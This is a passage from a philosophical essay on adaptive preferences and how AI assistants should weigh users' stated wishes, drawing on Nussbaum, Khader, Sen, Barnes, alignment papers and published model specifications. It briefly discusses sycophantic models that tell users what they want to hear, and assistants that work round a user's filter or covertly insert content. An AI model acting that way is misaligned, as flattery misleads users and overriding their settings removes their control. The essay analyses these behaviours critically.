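Khader avoids saying that the bad conditions caused the preference, because that would suggest that the person was a mere victim of them. A helper who uses her definition therefore doesn't have to do the causal inquiry that Enoch's account requires. Her definition is also harder to meet, because it covers only preferences that are inconsistent with *basic* flourishing. If the woman in the wage case lives reasonably well on 15 an hour, her acceptance of the rate may not qualify. Nussbaum's list would still count the discrimination as a failure of affiliation. Jayamma, who did heavier work for less and supported a family on it, fits Khader's definition better.

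Khader describes three mistakes that outsiders make when they look for adaptive preferences. First, they take a choice among poor options for a full statement of what someone wants. An assistant would make this mistake if it read the request for longer hours as a lack of interest in a pay rise. Second, they overlook that pursuing one part of flourishing may require giving up another. A woman may agree to sex that risks HIV because refusing would endanger her income and physical safety, which does not mean that she is indifferent to her health or unable to stand up for herself. Third, they mistake an unfamiliar way of flourishing for a lack of it. A developer who had changed cities four times might make this mistake about the man who wants to stay in his town.

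Khader also denies that people with adaptive preferences lack autonomy. A development worker who thinks they do will blame their attitudes and try to talk them out of their values, when they may be choosing sensibly and need better options. Khader adds that they still want some of what is good for them, and a helper can build on that. Nussbaum's own description of Jayamma supports this, since Jayamma firmly defended her bodily integrity while putting up with her wages.

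The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that Khader draws a conclusion about what autonomy is from premises about how to treat people. A woman may lack autonomy even if telling her so would be disrespectful or useless. This is a fair objection to the argument as a theory of autonomy, but a helper deciding what to say to her can follow Khader's advice without settling whether she is autonomous.

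She proposes that outsiders begin with a vague, minimal idea of flourishing and work out with the people concerned what it requires in their lives before changing anything. She calls this deliberative perfectionism, where perfectionism is the view that some ways of living are better than others whether or not anyone prefers them. When someone has chosen rationally under bad conditions, outsiders should try to change the conditions rather than the preference.

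Deliberation can turn up harms that an outsider would miss. Some women who earn more suffer more violence at home, so Khader does not count extra income as empowerment unless it leads to greater flourishing. The reviewer thinks this lets violent men determine whether extra income counts as empowerment, and would raise women's income while also working to reduce the violence. An assistant can do little about a violent husband, but before drafting the request in the wage case, it could ask the woman whether a pay rise would cause her any trouble.

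### Who writes the list?

Someone has to write any list of goods, and Nussbaum, a professor in Chicago, wrote this one. Sen has refused to endorse a list, apparently because he thinks people should settle such matters through democratic discussion. Nussbaum calls her list open to revision and lets each country work out the details, but she thinks Sen needs a list because he speaks of freedom as a general good, and some freedoms conflict. An employer's freedom to discriminate by sex, for example, reduces the freedom of the women who work for him. Sen has answered that freedom is like male strength, which is good in itself although men can use it to beat women. Nussbaum finds this absurd when the freedom in question is unjust by definition. She also points out that many traditional ideas of justice made women second-class citizens, so leaving the content of justice open is especially risky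 for them.

Her argument shows that somebody must rank freedoms, but not that her own ranking is right. She would presumably agree, since she expects critics to dispute particular items.

Another objection is that the view is insulting to the people it is meant to help. Someone who discounts the woman's preference is telling her that she has misjudged her own life. In practice, people whose preferences count as adaptive may also lose their say in writing the list, if its authority comes from agreement among people whose preferences are reliable. Nussbaum can answer that she derives the list from an argument about dignity and gives desire only a supporting role, but that makes the agreement of the people concerned matter less.

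A helper who discounts someone's preference should at least be clear about when to do so. Terlazzo (2014), in *The Perfectionism of Nussbaum's Adaptive Preferences*, criticizes Nussbaum for relying on the concept of adaptive preferences without giving a clear account of it. *The Importance of Disambiguating Adaptive States in Development Theory and Practice* (2020), which supports Khader's general approach, argues that development writers use the term for several states of mind, and that the differences affect what an agency should do.

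Harriet Baber would avoid the insult by rejecting the diagnosis. *When Microcredit Doesn't Empower Poor Women* describes her as holding that women like Jayamma make rational choices under constraint. *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?* (2017) likewise argues that critics of preference utilitarianism have misunderstood what a preference is. A woman who takes the best of several bad options may still prefer a better one that nobody has offered her, and in that case a theory based on preferences can explain why she is badly off. This probably describes many real cases, but not all, because some women go on preferring a subordinate position after a small loan has given them an income of their own.

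Critics also accuse feminists who apply such standards abroad of imposing their own culture. Nussbaum replies that she offers the list as a basis for persuasion, and would reserve military and economic sanctions for grave crimes against humanity. She adds that anyone who values a variety of cultures must insist on religious freedom and free speech everywhere, and so already accepts some universal standards. Khader answers that her own idea of flourishing is too minimal to belong to any one culture, and that respectful deliberation can find common ground.

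Khader admits that her approach has trouble with people who still do not prefer to flourish after the deliberation. The reviewer suggests asking whether such preferences also harm others by helping to keep an oppressive system going. In the wage case, the woman's preference might harm her colleagues.

### Well-being as a target for AI

Gabriel sees two main advantages in aligning AI with people's interests. Such a system would not help users harm themselves, and would be less likely to harm other people on a user's behalf. He also thinks that people disagree less about well-being than about what it is rational to want. Most people agree that well-being includes health, security, education and relationships, and researchers can collect data on these.

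But Gabriel does not think interests are enough. Scapegoating an innocent person to avert violence might serve a society's collective interest, but it would still be wrong for an AI system to help. A system would also need principles for weighing one person's interests against another's, and for deciding whether animals and future people count. He ends up treating human interests as a rough limit on what AI may do. That limit would do little for the woman in the wage case, because helping her get longer hours need not make her worse off than she is now.

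London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, went further and built a mathematical model of assistance on Sen's and Nussbaum's ideas. A person has resources x (including information), personal characteristics c such as health and skills, and a society with conditions s. By using the resources in some way f, the person achieves a set of "functionings", meaning things they do and are:

b = f(x; s, c)

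The person's freedom, Q, is the set of b they could achieve. Their real freedom, Q*, contains only those b that reach a minimum θ on each of Nussbaum's ten capabilities. These invented scores show how this could work in the wage case, with two capabilities and a minimum of 5 for each.

| Option | Bodily health | Equal standing at work | In Q*? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 hours at 15 | 7 | 3 | No |
| 40 hours at 15 | 6 | 3 | No |
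| 34 hours at 18 | 7 | 6 | Yes |

The woman can now have only the first option, so her real freedom, Q*, is empty. An assistant that gets her 40 hours enlarges Q but leaves Q* empty. If it could get her the men's rate, it would lift her above a minimum she could not reach before, which London and Heidari regard as the most significant kind of benefit.

They also count it as assistance when a system helps a person advance their own life plan. A function v represents this plan by measuring how well each b serves the goals the person holds on reflection. If the woman wants the extra money for her daughter's training, helping her with the hours is also assistance. The model allows for a person who chooses to fall below a minimum, such as someone who works very long hours because the job fulfils them, and distinguishes them from a person who has no real freedom to rest.

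London and Heidari think paternalism can occasionally be justified. In their example, a man knows that his friend wants the uptown train, sees her step onto the downtown one while deep in conversation, and pulls her off. Unjustified paternalism occurs when someone changes another person's options to those they consider best for that person, and at least one of these things is true:

- they have misjudged the person's goals and values
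- the person was acting on informed and considered values, and not in ignorance
- they could have given the person the information and let them choose
- the means they use burden the person more than missing the benefit would.

An assistant that slipped distant jobs into the man's results would fail this test, because it could have told him about them instead. His filter, by contrast, resembles a program that London and Heidari approve of, which people install to stop themselves from sending messages when drunk. They approve partly because users set the limits themselves, and partly because the limits are narrow and temporary. The man's filter has no end date, and adding one would make it more like that program, which is one reason to do so.

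The wage case is harder for the model. London and Heidari treat a person's values, v, as fixed and leave changes in them to later work. If the woman's considered values include being content with her rate of pay, acting against them counts as unjustified paternalism, even if years of discrimination produced them. But the minimum levels do not depend on her values, so we can still use the model to show that she lacks something. An assistant that followed the model would try to make equal pay available to her and let her decide whether to take it, much as Nussbaum recommends for governments.

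### A mode that users choose

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that training language models on people's immediate ratings encourages sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Someone who keeps asking a sycophantic model whether an admirer who has gone silent is just busy will get a comforting answer each time. No single answer is bad, but after some weeks the person may have put off looking honestly at the situation.

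Anderson and colleagues want every provider to offer at least one mode that it has trained and tested for users' long-term well-being. Users would choose whether the assistant acts as a concierge that does what they ask, a collaborator that thinks with them, or a coach that challenges them. The developer would reward results such as less regret and steady progress towards a goal. The method that takes the fewest resources is to score each reply for features that psychologists link to well-being, such as inviting the user to see another person's point of view. Training a model to predict from part of a conversation how things will turn out takes more. Following users over time and comparing whole conversations by their results takes the most.

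They answer the charge of paternalism by saying that users choose the mode, can overrule it or switch it off, and get a short explanation, based on their own goals and the evidence, whenever the assistant disagrees with them. They concede that some paternalism remains, since the default setting and the names of the modes can still steer people, and they want auditors to check these too. The answer seems good enough for the man in the relocation case, since turning on the coach would mean agreeing in advance to some argument about his filter.

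The woman has no such reason to turn it on. She thinks her rate is fine and wants help with a letter to her employer, which looks like the kind of everyday task Anderson and colleagues would leave to the ordinary assistant. They suggest that a well-being mode should watch for signs of trouble, such as distress, lost sleep or growing dependence, and ask whether the user wants a different role. A calm request for longer hours shows none of these signs. Even if she chose the mode, its measures might miss the problem. Regret and life satisfaction are self-reported, and Sen argued that people who have adapted to deprivation underreport it.

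The coach could still appeal to a goal she does have. She wants a larger weekly income, and the coach could point out that the men's rate would let her earn it in fewer hours. This explanation is tied to her own aims, as the proposal requires, and it might persuade her even if the inequality never bothers her.

A provider could also ask every user to choose a role at the start, so that nobody has to recognize the need for a choice first. She might pick the coach for help with her sleep and find herself discussing her pay with it a month later. If she picked the concierge, it would write the letter about longer hours.

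## The case for holding an assistant to the standards of its role

Whether the woman hears about her pay should perhaps not depend on which mode she picks. If she took the same letter to a solicitor, he would tell her that she might have a claim to equal pay, because it is his job to tell any client in her position. He would not need to find out whether she had adapted to her rate of pay, or hold a theory of what makes a life go well.

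Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want developers to hold AI systems to standards of this kind, suited to each system's role and agreed by the people with a stake in it. They call the approach they reject "preferentist", a word borrowed from Baber's work on welfare, and divide it into four theses. Most work on alignment assumes at least two of these.

### Four assumptions about preferences

Preferentists assume that people behave roughly as if they were maximising a utility function, which gives each outcome a single score. The usual models allow for random slips, but people also err systematically. For example, they fear a loss more than they value an equal gain, and their choices change with the wording of the question. A researcher who corrected for every known bias would still misread people wherever their choices reflected a bias not yet identified.

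Having the system learn a person's biases along with their preferences does not solve this. Armstrong and Mindermann showed in 2018 that the same behaviour fits very different combinations of the two, including one in which a person always works against their preferences. The man's refusals in the relocation case could come from a love of home, an exaggerated fear of leaving it, or a longing to leave combined with a habit of doing the opposite of what he wants. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest models in which people make sensible use of limited time and attention, which would rule out some of the less plausible explanations.

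Scoring options with a single number assumes that people can measure everything they care about on one scale. Suppose a man cannot decide between staying near his family and moving for better work. If he were indifferent, a slightly higher salary for moving should settle it. If he is still torn, he has no exchange rate between the two values, and a utility function would impose one. A model could instead keep a separate score for each value, and rank one option above another only if it scores at least as high on every value and higher on at least one.

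| Option | Time with family | Work in his trade |
|---|---|---|
| Local job outside his trade | 9 | 2 |
| Local job in his trade | 9 | 5 |
| Job two hours away | 4 | 9 |

An assistant using this model could recommend the second job over the first. It could not rank either one against the job two hours away, so it would leave that choice to him.

Preferentists next claim that rational agents, human or artificial, maximise expected utility. A common argument is that someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A would pay for each swap and end up where they started, only poorer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that agents can avoid such exploitation without ranking every possible outcome, so developers can build more limited, tool-like systems whose preferences are consistent only within a task. They also point out that expected utility theory does not determine which preferences are acceptable.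 The woman in the wage case would be rational by this standard if she consistently did not care about the men's rate.

Preferentists define alignment with one person as satisfying that person's preferences. This makes sense for a narrow task, such as sorting jobs by travel time, in which the person is happy to put everything on one scale. But a general assistant deals with someone whose preferences change over the years and differ between home and work, so it is unclear which preferences it should match. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead align such an assistant with the ideal of a good assistant.

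Preferentists combine many people's preferences by adding them together. The total may not measure anyone's welfare, and people can gain by misreporting their preferences. For example, an employer who rated an assistant's answers could mark down every mention of pay. Adding up ratings also confuses how much raters like an answer overall with whether they think it meets a particular norm. Suppose, as before, that 80 of every 100 raters prefer the answer that only helps the woman ask for longer hours, perhaps because it is short and friendly. If the developer asked them whether a good adviser would leave out a pay gap that costs her 90 a week, many of the 80 might say no.

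Under the four theses, developers would look for one set of preferences that every system could serve. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues instead expect many systems, each with its own agreed norms. For example, withholding the answer to a sum may be good practice for a tutor but would be a fault in a calculator.

### Preferences as evidence

A good assistant still needs to know what people want, but on this view a preference is evidence about how to do the job well and does not determine what the job is. In the relocation case, the man's request is good evidence that he wants a quieter search. The assistant should set the filter because of the norm of respecting his decisions, and should mention the forty hidden jobs because of a norm of being open about what a tool leaves out. If he answers that he knows about them and his mother is ill, that is further evidence, and the assistant has no reason to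 mention the jobs again.

This proposal differs from Russell's when the assistant is almost certain that the man would prefer a distant job. Russell's machine might then work round the filter, whereas a careers adviser would tell him what she thought but would not apply in his name.

Treating preferences as evidence requires some way of telling what they are evidence of. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that a ranking of options does not distinguish between a person's values, impulses, addictions and responses to pressure. Someone who puts their career before their relationships produces the same ranking whether they are ambitious or their family is pushing them. Economists and philosophers have tried to correct such rankings, for instance by counting only informed preferences. The paper replies that the ranking itself cannot show what counts as being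 fully informed, so anyone correcting it has to bring in a view about what matters. This is close to Enoch's complaint about idealisation.

One proposal is to build "thick models of value", which would record what a person values, why, and how one value supports another. A person might care about their health to be there for their children, or about honesty because it makes trust possible. These models would restrict what can count as a value, much as grammar restricts what can count as a sentence, without choosing anyone's values for them. They should also distinguish a change of mind that the person would endorse on reflection from one that outside pressure produced.

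With such a model, an assistant might record that the man wants to stay because he looks after his mother, and infer that an evening shift in town could be worse for him than a day job half an hour away. His clicks on local jobs would not support that inference. In the wage case, the assistant would need to ask why the rate is fine, since "they'd never agree to more" and "money isn't important to me" are different reasons for accepting it.

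Edelman and colleagues concede that thick models are still mostly theoretical, with few working examples. They would also depend on what people report. If the woman sincerely gives the second answer because she has never been able to imagine earning more, the assistant may record her resignation as a value.

### An adviser that reasons with its user

Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, offers a way to question such an answer without imposing an outside standard. He imagines a personalised adviser meant to help people live better by their own standards. It would use interviews and behavioural data to build one model of the user as they are and another of the person they hope to become. If the user asked whether to eat a meat dish that a generous host had offered, the adviser would look for the reply most likely to bring the two closer together.

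People's hopes are often vague, contradictory or unrealistic, and they change. Lang calls this the Anchoring Problem. An adviser that held people to their original values would treat real growth as backsliding, while one that adopted each new set of values at once would approve changes people made only because they lost their nerve.

Lang proposes what he calls co-reasoning, in which the adviser points out gaps between what the user claims to value, what they hope to value and how they act, and the two of them discuss what to make of them. The adviser should resist a radical change of course unless there is a radical reason for it, such as a transformative experience. Lang wants the adviser to have more authority than a flatterer but less than someone who decides for the user.

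Suppose the man once told his adviser that he hoped to start an electrical firm, and the training he needs is available only in the city. The adviser could ask whether the filter means he has given up the plan or is putting it off out of fear. If he says he stopped wanting the firm after watching his brother run one, the adviser should update what it believes about him.

The wage case seems to offer less to discuss, since the woman has no hope of higher pay that her conduct could contradict. But if she has told her daughter never to work for less than the boys, the adviser could ask why that advice does not apply to her. The question would appeal to a value she already holds, whereas Superson's condition about equal worth required her to accept a new one. If she has raised her daughter to expect less too, the adviser has no such inconsistency to point out.

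### What the published rules require

Two AI companies have published detailed accounts of how their general assistants should behave. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 21 January 2026) sets out the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for its model Claude, and Anthropic uses it in training. OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to handle situations their instructions do not cover.

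| Point | Claude's constitution | OpenAI's Model Spec |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Respect people's right to decide matters within their own lives | Strengthen people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves |
| Well-being | Weigh the person's long-term well-being as well as their immediate wishes | Attend to the circumstances of the people affected, and follow relevant social and professional norms |
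| Unasked advice | Share relevant information by default, and point out apparent mistakes while respecting the person's decision | Check when a person might not endorse their request on reflection |
| Flattery | Do not flatter people or encourage reliance for its own sake | Stay objective unless someone asks for a particular slant, and do not infer that they want one from what they seem to want to hear |

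Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) is the source for the Spec's wording on autonomy and well-being, and Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) is the source for the rule about slant. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) highlights the point about reflection as one of the changes.

Anthropic and OpenAI agree on a good deal. Amanda Askell, one of the lead authors of Anthropic's constitution, told Axios that people like others to look out for them "without being paternalistic" (*How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"*, 2026). In *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI compared its models to a high-integrity human assistant and wanted them to give critical feedback when appropriate. OpenAI has also limited the assistant's role as a companion. Its *Model Release Notes* describe an October 2025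 update that discouraged language that could isolate users or make them emotionally reliant on the assistant.

They differ more in method. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules with Anthropic's emphasis on character. OpenAI's models follow a chain of command in which OpenAI sets limits, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work within the limits set by both. Anthropic relies more on explaining its reasons to Claude and hoping that Claude will apply them with good judgement.

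One example in the new Spec resembles the relocation case. Infobae reports that when a model helps someone compare job offers, it may use priorities the person mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, if it shows these assumptions and lets the person correct them. So if the man had once said he wanted to live near his mother, the assistant could rank jobs by distance from her house, as long as it told him it was doing so.

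In the wage case, both documents seem to support mentioning the men's rate. They give less guidance once the woman says she already knows it. Concern for her long-term well-being might be a reason to return to the subject, and respect for her decision a reason to drop it. Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have answers that several considerations already support, so they do not teach a model how to handle hard cases. Edelman and colleagues argue more broadly that rules written in ordinary language do not specify what a value is or how values relate to each other. A developer therefore has to trust the model's interpretation and keep patching the rules when vague principles fail in new situations.

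The documents also don't show how the models actually behave. Anthropic warns that Claude's answers might not always live up to the constitution, and CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports a similar admission from OpenAI.

### The adviser, the doctor and the solicitor

Comparing an assistant with established professions makes the standards of its role more definite. A good careers adviser would accept that the man wants to stay in his town. She would tell him if most of the work in his trade was elsewhere, ask how far he would be willing to travel, and perhaps check at their next appointment whether anything had changed. Nobody would think her questions insulting, but he would have grounds for complaint if she kept sending him vacancies in the city.

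Medicine offers a closer parallel to the man's inexperience, because patients routinely choose between operations they have never had. A good doctor still gives their preferences weight, describes the likely results, including what other patients found hard, and lets them decide. An assistant could do the same for the man, using accounts from people who have moved.

The solicitor's duty in the wage case arises from the facts about the woman's pay, whatever her state of mind. He would tell a client about the claim whether she was contented or angry, and he would do the same for a well-paid man whose employer had cheated him out of a bonus. An assistant held to this standard would not single out underpaid women for extra questions, though it might under Enoch's account. It would also mention any deadline for making a claim, which matters whether or not the woman minds the unfairness.

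The comparisons conflict over what to do after she says no. A doctor will often ask a smoker about cigarettes again at the next visit. A solicitor who has given clear advice and received clear instructions will usually write the letter without reopening the question. A general assistant may help the woman with both her health and her job, so it is not obvious which practice it should follow. One reasonable compromise would be to raise pay again only if something important changes, such as a colleague winning a similar claim. Enoch's account led to much the same advice, but it first required an inquiry into why she accepts her rate.

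Professionals also have duties of loyalty that an assistant may lack. A solicitor acting for the employer would have to tell the woman that he could not advise her, so she would know to look elsewhere. If her employer supplied the assistant and instructed it not to discuss pay, she might take its silence to mean there was nothing to discuss.

### When the standards have adapted too

Circumstances shape the standards of a role, just as they shape preferences. Many doctors once thought it good practice to hide a cancer diagnosis from the patient, and careers advisers steered girls towards typing. Both groups could sincerely have said that they were meeting their profession's standards. If people who had grown used to unequal pay negotiated the norms for an assistant, they might agree that it should never mention a colleague's wages unless someone asks. The rules would then reflect the same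 adaptation as the woman's preferences, and an assistant that followed them perfectly would not help her.

The companies that write the rules have their own interests. The overview to the October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* listed protecting the company from legal and reputational harm among its goals. Such a goal can be proper, but it might make a company prefer an assistant that avoids telling users they may have a claim against their employer. Edelman and colleagues describe how an aim can change as it passes through a business. A user's wish for meaningful connection becomes engagement for the recommender system, then daily users for the company, then quarterly revenue for its investors.

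OpenAI has asked the public for comments and revised parts of the Spec in response, as its release notes record. This falls short of negotiation because the company decides which comments to accept.

Contractualists can reply that a norm is not justified merely because people accept it. In Scanlon's version, a principle fails if someone could reasonably reject it, given how it would affect them and how much the alternatives would burden everyone else. A rule that assistants should stay silent about unequal pay unless a user asks could cost women in the wage case 90 a week without their knowing. A rule that required one clear sentence would burden other users very little, and an employer can hardly object that it makes his unfairness easier to detect. The women would therefore have good grounds to reject the rule of silence, even if they never thought of doing so.

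This answers the objection, but it makes the view depend more on a theory of the good than it first appeared to. Someone has to decide which complaints are reasonable, and the decision about unequal pay relies on the same idea of equal standing that Nussbaum put on her list. A contractualist can reply that the theory needs only a view about what people owe each other and leaves open how the woman should live, since she could still turn down the higher rate. But if the people judging what is reasonable have also adapted, asking them to reason about hypothetical agreement may not correct the error.

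An outside standard would provide some check. In *Claude's AI Constitution Series*, Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues urge Anthropic to tie the constitution's undefined ethical terms to human rights law, including the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The Declaration recognises a right to equal pay for equal work, so an assistant held to it would have a reason, independent of local opinion and the company's view of its own risks, to mention the men's rate.

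Developers could also ask people for their judgements about norms separately from their preferences, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest. The two can differ in someone who has adapted to her circumstances. The woman may say that her own rate is fine, yet object to a rule that would let an assistant keep the men's rate from her daughter. If she and others like her had a real part in writing the rules, that objection could count even though she has no complaint about her own pay. But if no one around her had ever seen a woman earn the men's rate, she might accept the rule for her daughter too.

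## Are people who have adapted wrong about their own lives?

People who hold any of the five views have to decide how far to believe a person who says that a bad arrangement suits them. Sen's work on deprivation suggests that an outsider with good evidence may sometimes know better. Many disabled people reply that outsiders pity them for lives they are content with. Both sides can cite evidence that compares what people say about their lives with some other standard, and the strength of that evidence depends largely on how good the standard is.

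### The widows near Calcutta

In the 1944 survey near Calcutta that Sen cites, widowers were about eighteen times as likely as widows to say they were ill or in indifferent health. Famine had struck Bengal the year before, and widows were generally the more deprived group, so it is hard to believe the widows were so much healthier.

But the survey does not show that the widows were wrong about their health. Both groups rated their own health, so the gap could come from widowers who exaggerated as well as from widows who understated. The widowers may also have felt worse because they had lost the wives who used to look after them. In *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts*, Sen (1987) distinguishes people's well-being from their perceptions of it, but a survey answer may match neither. A widow could have known she was ill and not told a stranger, especially if her in-laws were listening.

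Widows and widowers may also differ in age and health. Jensen, in *Caste, Culture, and the Status and Well-Being of Widows in India*, cites later figures in which about 55 per cent of Indian women over sixty were widowed, compared with about 15 per cent of men. One reason is that husbands are on average six years older than their wives. A man who outlives a younger wife may be quite old by then. If healthier widowers also found it easier to remarry, the men who remained widowers would be a frail group. These differences could explain some of the gap in the survey, but probably not all of it. To learn who was mistaken, a doctor would have had to examine the same men and women and compare the findings with their answers.

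### The disability paradox

Research on disability suggests that outsiders make mistakes too. Albrecht and Devlieger (1999), in *The disability paradox*, interviewed 153 people with disabilities. Of those whose disabilities were moderate to serious, 54.3 per cent said that their quality of life was good or excellent, although most outside observers would have thought their daily lives undesirable. This is evidence against the assumption that a serious disability always makes a life miserable, though it is consistent with many of these people having lives that were going badly.

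Gill (1999), in *Facts About Disability and 'Quality of Life'*, reports a more direct comparison, which K. A. Gerhart and colleagues published in 1994. Among people whose spinal injuries had paralysed all four limbs, 86 per cent rated their quality of life as average or better. Only 17 per cent of emergency doctors, nurses and technicians thought theirs would be average or better if they were paralysed in the same way. Gill also lists a study in which 190 physically disabled people and 195 non-disabled people did not differ in life satisfaction, frustration or mood, though a study of that size could easily miss a small difference.

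Gill helped the campaign group Not Dead Yet compile this list for use against supporters of assisted suicide, so it may leave out less favourable studies. The two groups also answered different questions, because the emergency staff had to imagine the life that the paralysed people were describing from experience. Still, the gap between 86 and 17 per cent is large, and medical training evidently did not prevent it.

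Some professionals explain the gap by rejecting the patients' answers. In an article published by the American Medical Association (2005), a researcher recalls presenting such findings at his institution, where one of its leaders congratulated him on showing "just how deep these people's denial runs". No patient's answer could count against this view if contented answers are treated as denial and unhappy ones as honest.

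### Better lives, new standards and poor forecasts

Suppose a woman rates her life 8 out of 10 before a spinal injury, 3 a month after it, and 7 two years later. At the time of the injury, her neighbour predicts that her rating will fall to 3 and stay there. The gap between the neighbour's 3 and the woman's 7 has several possible explanations, which may all be partly true.

Her life may have improved because she has learned to drive with hand controls, found work she likes, and come to care less about running and more about her friends. If so, her 7 is accurate. Some of the improvement comes from a change in what she wants, which a critic might call adaptation, but on a desire theory such as Heathwood's it still benefits her.

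She may instead be using the scale differently. When she says 7, she might mean that her life is good for someone who uses a wheelchair, and by the standard she used before the injury it might be a 5. The paralysed people in Gerhart's study could have done something similar, because "average" depends on whom a person compares themselves with. To check, a researcher could ask the woman to re-rate her life before the injury. If she still gives it 8, her standard has probably not moved much. If she now gives it 10, her standard may have shifted, although she may also remember those years as better than they were. The researcher could also ask how many hours she slept last night, or ask about her mood at random moments, because such answers depend less on what she thinks a good life is.

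The neighbour may also have made a poor forecast. She may have pictured the first month, with its pain and time in hospital, and assumed that the rest would be like it. Emergency staff may be especially prone to this error, because they meet patients within hours of an injury and rarely see them two years later. A researcher could describe to the neighbour how people usually adjust and ask her to predict again. If she raised her 3 to a 6, her failure to foresee adjustment would account for most of the gap.

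The studies by Albrecht and Devlieger and by Gerhart show that the gap exists, but we cannot determine from their percentages alone how much of it each explanation accounts for.

### Barnes and the charge of adaptation

The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes (2016) argues that a physical disability is, in itself, merely a way of being different. She has also argued that treating disabled people's contentment as adaptive assumes what it is supposed to prove.

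Adaptation alone cannot discredit what a person says, so a critic who dismisses disabled people's testimony must also claim that they have settled for something worse. But their testimony is evidence about whether a disabled life is worse. A critic who dismisses it by assuming that disability is bad cannot then use the dismissal to support that assumption.

Carter explains in *Minority Minds* that Barnes accepts that a disability can frustrate someone's plans, so that acquiring it is a real loss. A violinist who loses the use of a hand would be an example. Another person may value a disability and experience it as a gain. Barnes limits these claims to physical disabilities, and Carter asks whether they extend to mental ones.

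In her 2016 reply to the philosophers Guy Kahane and Julian Savulescu, Barnes adds that discussing a marginalised group raises special problems about knowledge, which she thinks they overlooked. Most people find it obvious that blindness makes a life worse, but their opinion is weaker evidence because they formed it knowing little about how blind people live.

A critic could avoid Barnes's charge by looking at how a preference changed. Suppose a man stopped caring about walking on the day his doctor said he would never walk again, and began to care again when he heard of a possible cure. Elster could suspect sour grapes here without assuming that walking is better than using a wheelchair. But that suspicion rests on evidence about one man, so it would not justify a general suspicion of disabled people. It also hardly applies to someone disabled since birth, who never had a different preference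 to lose.

Another reply is that Barnes's argument could also stop us from discounting the contentment of malnourished villagers, since calling it adaptive assumes that malnutrition is bad for them. In Barnes's defence, this assumption can be checked, because malnutrition weakens people and shortens their lives whatever they say about it. Her argument lets critics discount a contented report if they have independent evidence of harm. In the case of disability, they would also have to show that the harm comes from the disability and would remain if buildings had ramps and employers did not discriminate. Begon, in *Disability, rationality, and justice* (2018), argues that distrusting people whom others already ignore does them an injustice, but that if we accept every contented report at face value, we may never notice or correct real deprivation.

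A disabled person who says "My life is good" is judging a life they know well. If they say "My life is no worse than it would have been without my disability," they are comparing it with another life, one that a person disabled from birth has never lived. Most of their critics have never lived with the disability, so they also lack experience of one side of the comparison. People who became disabled as adults have lived both with and without a disability, so Mill would presumably have consulted them first.

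In the wage case, the woman's loss of 90 a week is evidence of harm whether or not her contentment is adaptive, so Barnes's argument gives no reason to ignore it. The argument does count against a helper who has found no loss of any kind and still insists that she must be unhappy underneath.

### Does choosing or losing an option change what people like?

If people can adapt without noticing, psychologists should be able to produce a small version of the effect in a laboratory. Brehm's *Postdecision Changes in the Desirability of Alternatives* (1956) reported an experiment with 225 female students at the University of Minnesota. Each student rated eight household articles, such as a toaster, a desk lamp and a portable radio, from 1 to 8. She could then choose one of two articles as payment. Brehm's assistant boxed the one she chose and put it with her belongings. Later she rated all eight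 again.

When students chose between two articles they had rated similarly, the chosen one's rating rose by 0.26 points on average and the rejected one's fell by 0.66, in the groups that received no further information about either. Brehm adjusted these figures for the tendency of extreme ratings to drift back towards the middle. Brehm attributed the changes to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of having given up something good. Students who received an article as a gift did not come to like it more.

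For half a century, psychologists treated results like these as evidence that choosing changes what people like. In 2010, Chen and Risen pointed out in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* that the same pattern would appear even if what people liked had not changed.

Suppose 100 people each rate a toaster one point above a lamp. Ratings are imprecise, and in fact 75 of them prefer the toaster by an average of 1.5 points, while the other 25 prefer the lamp by 0.5. Everyone chooses what they really prefer, and then rates both articles again. Among the people who took the toaster, the average gap in its favour grows from 1 to 1.5, a shift of 0.5 towards the chosen article. Among those who took the lamp, the toaster's lead of 1 becomes a lead of 0.5 for the lamp, a shift of 1.5. The average shift is:

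(0.75 × 0.5) + (0.25 × 1.5) = 0.75

An experimenter would conclude that choosing had changed people's tastes by 0.75 points, when it had only revealed them. Leaving out the 25 who chose the lower-rated article does not solve the problem, because the other 75 still show a shift of 0.5 points. Brehm had left out 48 such students, although he checked that this could not account for his main results. Chen and Risen proved that a false shift appears whenever ratings measure liking imperfectly and choices depend at least partly on liking.

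They then tested this on 80 students, who ranked fifteen art prints twice and chose between the prints they had first ranked seventh and ninth. Half chose between the two rankings, and their chosen and rejected prints moved apart by 2.20 places. The other half chose only after the second ranking, yet their prints had already moved apart by 1.75 places, which their later choice could not have caused. Chance could easily produce a difference of this size between the groups. In a second study, 100 students knew that they would get the poster they picked, and the figures were 1.94 and 0.94. That difference is more suggestive, but it narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

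Later researchers tried to measure what remained after removing the false shift. Some used Chen and Risen's late-choice group as a comparison. *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm* (Izuma and Murayama, 2013) describes another design, in which Sharot and colleagues flashed two supposed holiday destinations on a screen for two thousandths of a second and asked people to choose between them. The screen actually showed meaningless letters, so the choice could not reveal a preference. People still came to like the destination they believed they had chosen, but not one that a computer had chosen for them.

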